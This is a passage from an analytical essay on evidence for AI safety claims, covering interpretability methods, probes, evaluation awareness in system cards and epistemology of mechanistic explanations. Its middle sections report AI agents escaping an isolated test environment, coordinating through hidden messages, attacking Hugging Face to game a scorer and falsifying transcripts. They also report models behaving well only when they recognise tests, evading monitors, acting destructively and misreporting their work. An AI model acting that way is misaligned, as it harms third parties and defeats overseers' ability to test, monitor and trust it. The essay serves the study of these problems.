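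The choice of replacement signal can make this much worse. Geng and colleagues studied a task in which the model must complete a range of years with a later date, and made pairs of circuits by editing a known one. The score picked the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals were resampled, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. In a separate check on 100 wrong rankings, restoring some of the model's normal signals corrected 96. Their standard for the better circuit also depends on resampling, so the experiment is better evidence that reasonable tests disagree than it is of which circuit the intact model uses. To address such disagreements, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) tests each circuit in six ways, including whether the same method finds a similar circuit from a different sample of prompts.

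### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation of a network may get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and then combine the results.

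The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly under interventions, in 159 places altogether.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of a network's hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less of the network unused. The researchers could not search a large model exhaustively. They accept that the problem might be smaller there, but think that someone would have to show why.

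Results from 2026 on language models are mixed. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent auditors would reach the same conclusion about how GPT-2 small, an early language model, does the task with Mary and John. Mahale ran the same circuit-finding tool with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers and how many components produced the behaviour. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one placed the behaviour in many components in early layers, and the next most common placed it in a few components in late layers.

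Using an agreed scoring method for the circuits reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only the layers that equal-sized circuits pointed to, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. About a third of the circuits had just ten connections, so some may be fragments of one mechanism rather than rival accounts of it. The study also covers only one model and one task.

Makou and colleagues found that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a word from earlier in the text, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues used the same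 search method throughout, whereas Mahale varied it and found circuits that also behaved differently. An auditor might therefore get stable results from one method without knowing whether another reasonable method would give the same results.

Yavuz found that in 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 neurons in a group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change it. This happened less often when the model was confident in its original answer (4 of 13 cases) than when it was not (13 of 15).

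A developer claiming that a model lacks a harmful behaviour may not need a unique explanation of the model, as long as every explanation that fits the evidence rules out that behaviour. The many explanations of the "exclusive or" network all predict the same outputs, because the researchers could check all four combinations of inputs. Two explanations of a language model could predict the same output for every tested prompt but different outputs for an untested one, and the developer has no list of the other explanations that would also fit.

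### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Without an answer key, researchers can also ask whether an internal description helps with a practical task. The largest test of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations down into features. Researchers hope that the features match the concepts a model uses, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations x as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

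x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a constant and the numbers f₁, f₂ and so on show how strongly each feature is present. There may be many thousands of possible features, but training pushes almost all of the numbers to zero for any given piece of text. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these features on recognising when a user wants to do harm. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, tricks to get round a model's training. Some harmless prompts quoted harmful text, for example to ask how many words it contained. The researchers expected a classifier based on a few features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would rely on real concepts rather than accidental patterns in the training data.

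The result was the opposite. An ordinary probe, trained directly on the activations, had an AUROC of 0.999 on new kinds of prompt and new jailbreaks. The best single feature could not fully separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training set. Classifiers that used about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. When the researchers trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its AUROC on the new prompts was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the reconstruction had discarded relevant information.

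The features also helped expose a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of training prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues from the data, which probably improved the ordinary probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), found that simpler methods could also uncover such problems, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. Smith's team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority after these results, but continued to use the autoencoders as one tool among others.

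The experiments do not settle whether models use concepts that people can understand. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not represent it as one feature. The probe's success also does not show how the model uses the information.

Attribution graphs are also built from features. Each graph traces how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the answer. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and even a successful graph describes only what happened on a single prompt.

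### Explanations checked on samples

Researchers check mechanistic accounts on samples of inputs too, although the accounts were appealing because they might cover inputs nobody has tested. Geng and colleagues, for example, used 100 prompts per task to score circuits and another 100 to see how well the circuits reproduced the model's answers. If a circuit agreed with the model on all of the second 100, the 3/n rule would give a 95% upper limit of 3% on how often they disagree. The developer's 100,000 clean tests gave a limit on violations a thousand times lower. An account supported only by such agreement would be a worse guide to untested prompts than the developer's tests.

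A larger sample may not solve this problem if the model has a hidden trigger. Suppose a few components do nothing until a certain string appears, and the string is not in the sample. Ablating them changes no answers on the sample, so a search for a small circuit will leave them out. The remaining circuit can still score 1 for faithfulness. It can also pass the completeness test, because the dormant components don't restore performance on the task when the circuit is disabled. The tests can all support the explanation without providing any evidence about the trigger.

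Defenders of mechanistic interpretability reply that an intervention tests a causal claim, which has consequences beyond the prompts in the experiment. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) defines the field partly by the requirement that explanations be causal and falsifiable. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that patching lets researchers refute their hypotheses about a model. A patch can also put the network into a state that no prompt in the sample produces, so it tests more than agreement on those prompts.

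The best support for this reply is a correct prediction about inputs that were not used to find the mechanism. Gao and colleagues' account of bracket matching predicted mistakes on long lists, and the network made them. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits worked on words from frequency groups that the search had not used. Yavuz's neuron groups had similar effects when the same question was reworded.

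Other results show that an explanation can fit some inputs but not others, even similar ones. Yavuz's groups had much weaker effects on questions about other subjects. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the published circuit for the Mary and John task failed systematically on some harmless inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that, among prompts from a single template, one scored 20 on a measure of unfaithfulness while most of the others scored low. The high score did not necessarily mean that the circuit lacked an important connection, because the measure can jump up and down as a circuit grows. A researcher looking for rare exceptions would therefore have trouble telling whether a high score came from a real failure of the circuit or from the measure itself.

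An account of a mechanism does make the inference from tested to untested prompts smaller. Because the weights are fixed, a component that receives the same inputs will compute the same result, whatever prompt they came from. The researcher still has to assume that nothing else in the network will interfere on an untested prompt. This may be a modest assumption for a claim about how a model closes quotation marks, but it is almost the whole of a claim that something is absent from the model. Compact proofs avoid the assumption by covering every input in a stated set, but only for very small networks.

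### Nanda's argument

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once believed that his field offered a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He was responding to the common argument, which he associated with Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability, that developers should look inside their models. According to this argument, a sufficiently capable deceptive AI could say whatever its developers wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

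Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard. The tools for reading a model's internals make errors, and researchers have no true description of those internals to check the results against, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. He thinks these problems would remain even if the model made no attempt to hide its thoughts. Theoretical work in cryptography supports his doubts by suggesting that someone could plant behaviours in a model that no practical method would find, even with access to all its weights.

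His conclusion applies only to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He is less sure what would happen if new methods appeared or if large numbers of AI systems worked on the problem. For now, he recommends combining many imperfect methods, because internal evidence may catch what behavioural tests miss. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail together.

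One reply is that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one if both pass equally well, whereas internal methods are merely unreliable. This is a good reason to collect internal evidence, as Nanda recommends, but it does not show that the evidence would be conclusive. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* also doubted that anyone could persuade other people that a model was deceptive without pointing to its behaviour.

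Other researchers are more hopeful about complete understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems built by people. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse circuits, says that researchers are finding ever simpler circuits that pass strict tests. He also thinks that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening in a model. His circuits are among the best evidence for this optimism, but they come from networks trained to be unusually easy to interpret.

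Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear score. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach favours whatever beats simple behavioural methods on today's tasks, whether or not it produces understanding. The objection matters most for claims that something is absent from a model. A probe can score almost perfectly on a benchmark of harmful prompts without giving the developer any reason to think that the model has no other way of causing harm.

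## Observation: what tests and internal inspection showed about real models

Models built for release have no planted trait for investigators to find. The evidence about them comes mostly from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model, and from inquiries after something has gone wrong. Most of it is developers' accounts of their own products. But unlike compact proofs and the best-understood circuits, it concerns the large models that people use.

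### Evaluation awareness in finished models

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A later version of a model may therefore look safer than an earlier one partly because it recognises more tests.

The same problem soon affected a model built for use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 honeypots that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of its responses mentioned the test. Apollo Research also tested the model and, as quoted in Fortune (2025), could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

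Anthropic did not publish the full results for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on tests about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In its explanation, quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic said the model often wrote that it was being tested. Because all the tests were variations on three stories, Anthropic expected the model to recognise the others as tests even when it didn't say so. The omission was reasonable, but it left the public without a figure for some of the most extreme behaviour that Anthropic tests for.

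One of Anthropic's methods suggests that a model can hold this information without mentioning it. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, give to each possible next word:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

If a word scores 1 under Sonnet 4 and 2 under Sonnet 4.5, setting α to 1 gives an amplified score of 3. The amplified model's output mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in one scenario where Sonnet 4.5's did not. Amplification can make a rare difference between two models visible in a small sample, but it does not measure how often the newer model would show that behaviour without amplification.

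System cards from 2026 report similar findings. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested, which the model does not always put into words. Transformer describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "remarkably aware of being evaluated". These findings cannot be combined into a measured trend because developers use different prompts and counting methods. The rise from 2% to 20.6% is easier to interpret because it comes from one training run.

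### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved worse if it had not noticed it was being tested. They picked 14 directions in its activations that might represent being in a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from paired prompts, much like the direction in Heidari and colleagues' probe. The researchers then reran the tests, pushing the activations away from one direction at a time.

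| Test set | Unaltered responses that mention a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered model | Misbehaviour with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, most directions led to misbehaviour in 1–5% of cases or in none. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features just as strongly led to no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase. This comparison is not fair for the four directions from paired prompts, because the researchers had not scaled them to the same strength. They had also tuned the strength to get the largest effect that left the model coherent, and the figure of 8–9% is the highest of 14 results. That figure is still below the rate for Sonnet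 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research prompts.

An experiment like this, unlike further clean tests, can help distinguish a harmless model from one that behaves well only because it recognises tests. If researchers suppress the recognition, only the model that relied on it should start to misbehave. If Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave on 40% of the research prompts whenever it failed to notice a test, roughly as Sonnet 4 did, the chance of it misbehaving on three or fewer of the 50 would be less than one in ten million.

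The calculation assumes that the suppression removes all recognition of tests, which is doubtful. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, when Anthropic repeated the experiment on that model in 2026, the suppression made it write less about tests but generally had little effect on its unexpressed awareness of them. A model that stops mentioning tests but still recognises them could go on behaving well because it knows it is being tested.

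Suppression may also do more than researchers intend. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to delete files that would expose its misconduct. The unaltered model refused, without mentioning a test. With one of the directions suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of the test had influenced the refusal. But the altered model did not discuss the deletion in its reasoning, which is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour, so the suppression may have made it reason less well. Anthropic also cannot rule out that some of the directions represent good conduct as well as the recognition of tests.

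To see whether the features matter when nobody interferes with them, the researchers collected 1,000 responses to the honeypots from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version mentioned tests too often for the comparison. Among responses that did not mention a test, activity in four of the features predicted good or bad behaviour slightly better than chance. These features therefore explain only a small part of why the model sometimes behaved well and sometimes badly.

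Suppression increased misbehaviour more in the earlier version than in the final one, sometimes raising it above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of the improvement during training. It adds that the model need not be deceiving anyone, because recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles. In that case, the model could have no disposition to deceive, but its test results would still overstate how well it behaves in use.

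The effects in later models were also modest. According to the passage thezvi quotes, suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 made it somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic says the tests may understate how open Opus 4.6 is to misuse in reality, or the model may check whether it is in a test as part of recognising misuse, and would do so with real users too. Thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports only modest effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour so far, but considers the trend worth watching.

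Tests had already shown that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. According to the model's card, Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that it was aware, while acting, that these actions were transgressive. If the researchers read the activations correctly, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would probably not be enough to prevent them.

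### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents, but they escaped from it.

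About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside research organisation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

ExploitGym was designed to measure how well the models could break into systems, and they succeeded. It was not designed to measure whether they would attack systems outside the task. OpenAI built a test for that only after the incident. In preliminary experiments with the new test, the models' tendency to attack such systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's products. A low violation rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and the same weights may behave very differently in another.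 Tests that replayed customers' conversations would have shown little about how this research model behaved when it had a very long time to work on a security problem.

OpenAI had other evidence, however. In May, agents in training whose tasks depended on files they could not reach had tried to get around the restrictions and started leaving one another messages. An internal team noticed some of this later that month. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents' behaviour showed problems without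 any explanation of the weights, but staff needed to connect several pieces of evidence, and the managers responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the messages were.

The agents also violated the usual 3/n rule's assumption that test runs are independent, because one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. An agent tested alone would have had no messages to read. The failures were also unevenly spread across tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. A sample of easier tasks could have shown almost no failures.

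### Explaining the behaviour afterwards

The first explanation for the agents' attack on Hugging Face was that they wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for these in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, after studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, METR's investigators concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR understands, no such check existed. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions.

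Both explanations rely on what the agents wrote and did. Reasoning text is a model's output, so it counts as behavioural evidence, although it can reveal plans that the model conceals in its final answers. It was unusually informative here because many agents wrote openly about cheating. But METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed, to try to deceive the scorer. METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

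OpenAI also examined training records. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs that produced the research model, and some of these attempts had earned rewards. This explains how the tendency arose, but not what mechanism inside the model produces it. Understanding that mechanism might help OpenAI find out whether further training had removed the tendency or only made it less visible.

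OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and extended its automatic monitoring of reasoning text. It says the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened. An incident on 20 September was a better test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, whereas in July OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice suspicious activity after agents first reached the internet. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI had said in August that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss an alert within 30 minutes.

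### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, after finding faults in it. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

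Mint adds that the new model was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The Hugging Face inquiry had similarly found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the unauthorised message board.

Behavioural tests are well suited to finding faults like these, which appear in what a model does and reports. The case does not show how many faults the same tests miss. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but does not name the evaluations or give scores.

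If developers release the models that pass their tests and shelve those that fail, they select for good behaviour, but they may also select for models that recognise tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, illustrates the problem. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests the model respected safety restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning is harder to monitor and it can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. These results can both be true, because the tests put the model in different situations, but they show how much a comparison between two models can depend on who chose the tests.

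### Internal inspection and release decisions

Cases in which internal inspection changed a decision to release a model are harder to find. OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra all concern its behaviour. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 says automated tests of the model's abilities supported the decision to release it with a particular level of safeguards. The card does not attribute any change in the release to the study of the model's internals, although it recommends making such studies a standard part of testing before release. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Internal evidence may have influenced decisions without companies disclosing it.

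In these cards, researchers mostly use internal inspection to decide how far to trust other evidence. The suppression experiments led Anthropic to call for more realistic tests. The company also accepts that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how it behaves in the real world, and that it would need to see the model act normally in a fully realistic, high-stakes setting.

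Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on testing language models, that a system card can be authoritative about the procedure a developer says it followed, but is not independent evidence that one model is safer than another. Developers usually publish these cards when they release a model, so the public record contains many more models that passed than failed. They also choose which experiments to run and which results to describe. A fault that a company reports in its own product is more convincing than a clean result, because the company has less reason to invent it.

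Outside investigations only partly solve this problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But its three investigators spent only six days at the company, OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their remit. The evidence that training rewarded the behaviour therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but that it considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators when it made some judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

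## Whether an account of the internals would give knowledge

An explanation of a model's internals might let a developer know that the model is safe, whereas a clean test record shows only that it is very likely to be safe. Whether the explanation gives knowledge depends on how good it is, and on why a newspaper report can let someone know that a lottery ticket lost when the odds alone cannot.

### Three grades of mechanistic evidence

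Suppose three developers have different kinds of evidence about a model's internal workings. Suppose also that the software always picks the most likely next word, so that chance doesn't affect the comparison.

The first developer has a proof, derived from the weights, that her model never writes a certain forbidden text on any input it can accept. A small program has checked every step.

The second has found a circuit that explains why his model refuses requests for help with chemical weapons. One component detects such requests and signals to others, which begin the refusal. When he disables the circuit, the model stops refusing, and when he activates it artificially, the model refuses harmless requests too. The circuit also works on wordings he did not use to find it. He believes the model will refuse the next ordinary request for help with chemical weapons.

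The third has a probe that flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. It has not flagged the latest response, and she believes the response is honest.

No developer of a large model has such a proof, and real circuits are rarely so tidy. The table shows how the six accounts of what statistical evidence lacks apply to each case.

| Condition | Proof over all inputs | Refusal circuit | Probe reading |
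|---|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Met through a common cause: the weights determine both the proof's result and the responses | Met in the same way: the components he tested will also produce the next refusal | Met: the activations behind this response produced the reading |
| Sensitivity | Met: the checker would have rejected a false result | Not met for the next request: if something blocked the circuit, he would still expect a refusal | Mostly met: the probe would probably have flagged a deceptive response |
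| Epistemic safety | Met, unless the checker could easily have failed | Met for ordinary requests, but not if users search for wordings that avoid the circuit | Met in the weak form only: a deceptive response could have escaped the probe |
| Normic support | Met: a violation would mean that the checker had failed | Met for ordinary requests: something must have blocked the circuit | Not met: a miss is one of the 5% she expects |
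| Relevant alternatives | Met for every input covered | Met only if he can properly ignore the chance of a blocked circuit | Partly met: the reading counts against deception like that in the probe's training examples |
| Explanation | Met: the proof succeeds because the model never writes the text | Met: the circuit explains the refusals he saw and implies the next one | Met only if the response's honesty, and not its style or topic, explains the low score |

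The entry on the proof's sensitivity is best read as a comparison with other models that training might have produced. For a fixed set of weights, the result is a mathematical truth, so it makes little sense to ask what the developer would have believed if it had been false. If training had produced a model that wrote the forbidden text, the checker would have rejected the proof. But the developer knows only the statement she proved, and a model can do a lot of harm without writing that text.

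The second developer fails the sensitivity condition just as the man with the rubbish bag does, since he would expect the bag to arrive even if it had snagged. On most of the other accounts, though, this developer is better placed than one who has only a clean test record. Adler's defence of knowledge about unexamined cases requires background reasons, which a test record lacks but a working circuit can supply.

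This advantage shrinks when the software picks words partly by chance, as it usually does. If a working circuit normally allows one harmful answer in 10,000, that answer needs no special explanation. The developer is again in a position like that of someone holding a lottery ticket, although he now knows why a harmful answer is unlikely.

### Another route to the same harm

Suppose the second developer makes the stronger claim that his model has no way of giving instructions for a chemical weapon. His experiments showed that one circuit produces refusals, but they give no evidence about whether the model would help a user who splits the task into twenty innocent-looking questions, none of which activates the detector.

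For this absence claim, nearly all the verdicts in the circuit column become negative. The components that could help such a user had no effect on his experiments, and his results would have been the same with or without this second route. Finding one would need no special explanation, since networks often do a task in more than one way. He cannot tell from his evidence whether the model has one route or two, and the absence of a second route does not help explain why he believes there is none.

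Epistemic safety is the exception, because if the model has no second route and could not easily have had one, his belief could not easily have been false. But then he is like Zhao's Jimmy, whose belief that he would not win was epistemically safe because of a fraud he had never heard of.

Insensitive evidence can still be good evidence. Mortini describes Maria, who walks down the same street every day and regularly sees a blue bus there. She does not see a bus hit a car on that street, but testifies that she saw a blue bus shortly before the crash. Her testimony would have been the same if a red bus had strayed off its route and hit the car. Mortini still considers it acceptable, because in most similar situations it would lead to the truth. A developer who had fully explained many similar models and never found a second route to the harm could be in Maria's position, but nobody has yet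 fully explained even one large model.

To exclude other routes, the developer can either account for every component that might contribute to the harm, which would come close to a proof, or search for other routes and rely on how often such searches succeed. Searching gives him statistical evidence, though this evidence may be much better than a clean test record if the model recognises tests.

### When a probe reading is statistical evidence

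A developer learns what a probe reading means from frequencies. She runs the probe on responses she already knows to be honest or deceptive, and counts how often it is right. The reading looks individualized at first, like a guard's report that he saw prisoner 54 attack, because it comes from the activations behind one particular response.

The absence of a flag multiplies the odds that a response is honest by 0.99/0.05, or about 20. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, about one unflagged response in 198,000 is deceptive. The developer can be more confident than before, but most of her confidence still comes from how rare deception is.

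Witnesses make mistakes too, and courts can estimate how often. On Martin Smith's account, a witness's mistake differs from a probe's because it calls for an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. A probe gives each response a score, and the scores of honest and deceptive responses overlap. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, she accepts in advance that the probe will classify some deceptive responses as honest.

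She could improve her position by finding out what the probe detects. Suppose experiments showed that the model cannot deceive anyone without using the direction the probe reads. A missed deception would then mean that something had gone wrong, and the reading would be more like testimony. But she would have to solve the problem of the second route to show that the model has no other way to deceive.

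DNA matches raise a similar difficulty. In an example from Mortini, a murderer leaves a hair at the scene, and the police find him because the hair's DNA matches a profile filed under his name. The profile is his dead identical twin's, which a laboratory had misfiled. The match is causally connected to the crime and would not have occurred if he had been innocent, but it identifies him by luck. A probe can be right by luck too. If all the deceptive examples in its training set were about money, it might flag a deceptive response only because the response mentions a bank.

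### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model can be reliable without giving its users knowledge. His main example, which draws on research by DeGrave and others, is a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients come from different sources, and they also differ in how much space appears above the patient's shoulders. The model learns to use this difference, along with real signs of disease, and scores very well in tests.

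If the model stays accurate in use, a doctor who relies on it will usually be right, but partly because of how patients happened to stand. Vandenburgh compares her to someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, but notes that the clock fails because of bad luck in the person's surroundings, whereas the X-ray model's method itself depends on luck. That makes the doctor's evidence more like the Blue Bus Company's market share. High accuracy can even come almost entirely from background statistics. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never detects it is right 98% of the time.

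Vandenburgh holds that people need knowledge before they can stop inquiring and act on a belief, so a model deserves trust only if its users can know that its outputs are correct. His test for whether they can know this is epistemic safety, which requires an output to be true both in the actual world and in the close possible worlds where the model gives the same output.

Interpretation helps researchers find the possible situations that matter. Software can highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's diagnosis. If it highlights the space above the shoulders, researchers can combine healthy lungs with the background of an infected patient's image and see whether the model still reports Covid. DeGrave's team made images like this, and the model did worse on them. The fault might not have shown in ordinary accuracy figures, because such images may never occur in practice.

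Vandenburgh does not claim that a trustworthy model must look sensible inside. Suppose a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, so the model is always right. An interpretation would correctly find that y affects the calculation, yet the output could not have been wrong. A suspicious feature is a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault.

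His argument applies directly to a probe, which is itself a small model whose outputs are true or false, but it needs several changes to apply to the safety of a language model. A true output, such as a working recipe for nerve gas, can be dangerous, so the developer's belief about how the model will behave, rather than the model's output, has to be epistemically safe. The space above the shoulders corresponds to any feature that makes a model behave well for the wrong reason, such as signs that it is being tested, and the altered X-ray corresponds to the same harmful request with those signs removed.

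The relevant possibilities also change when the claim is about a whole deployment rather than one output. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is close if its probability is above some threshold. His example is a Covid model that mistakes SARS for Covid. Its diagnoses can give knowledge where SARS is very rare, but not in a hospital with many SARS patients. A threshold is reasonable for one diagnosis, but a failure whose probability is below it on each request could still happen many times over a whole deployment.

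Vandenburgh also thinks that a model need not resist every possible trick. People can know what they see even though a determined joker could fool them with a painted mule, because normally nobody is trying to. This argument does not apply to a public chatbot, since some of its users will be looking for ways round its training. Vandenburgh himself accepts that a model may need stronger protection where its operators cannot control the inputs and sophisticated attackers are likely.

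### Evaluating the developer's understanding

Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic trained the sleeper agents, proposed in 2023 that evaluators should examine how well developers understand their models. In an understanding-based evaluation, developers would have to show what sort of model they had trained, and why training had produced it. The requirements would become stricter as models became more capable. Hubinger wanted these evaluations to supplement behavioural testing.

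Hubinger argues that a tester looking for deception may face a capable model that is trying to evade the test, whereas preventing deception from arising during training need not involve outwitting such a model. He thinks tests of ability suffer less from this problem. If a developer trains a model directly on a task, the training rewards it for using any skill it was hiding. But a deceptive model that behaves well in training already scores as well as an honest one, so training does nothing to expose it. Hubinger feared that if models came to count as safe once they passed behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to check for anything else.

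The main obstacle, as he acknowledged, is that nobody knows how a developer could prove that it understands a model. He considered several methods and found each of them insufficient:

- Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant, and checks that the behaviour stays the same. An explanation that treats the whole model as relevant passes automatically, because it leaves nothing to replace. Researchers at Redwood, a safety organisation, have tried to reduce this problem by training the explanations to leave out unnecessary parts.
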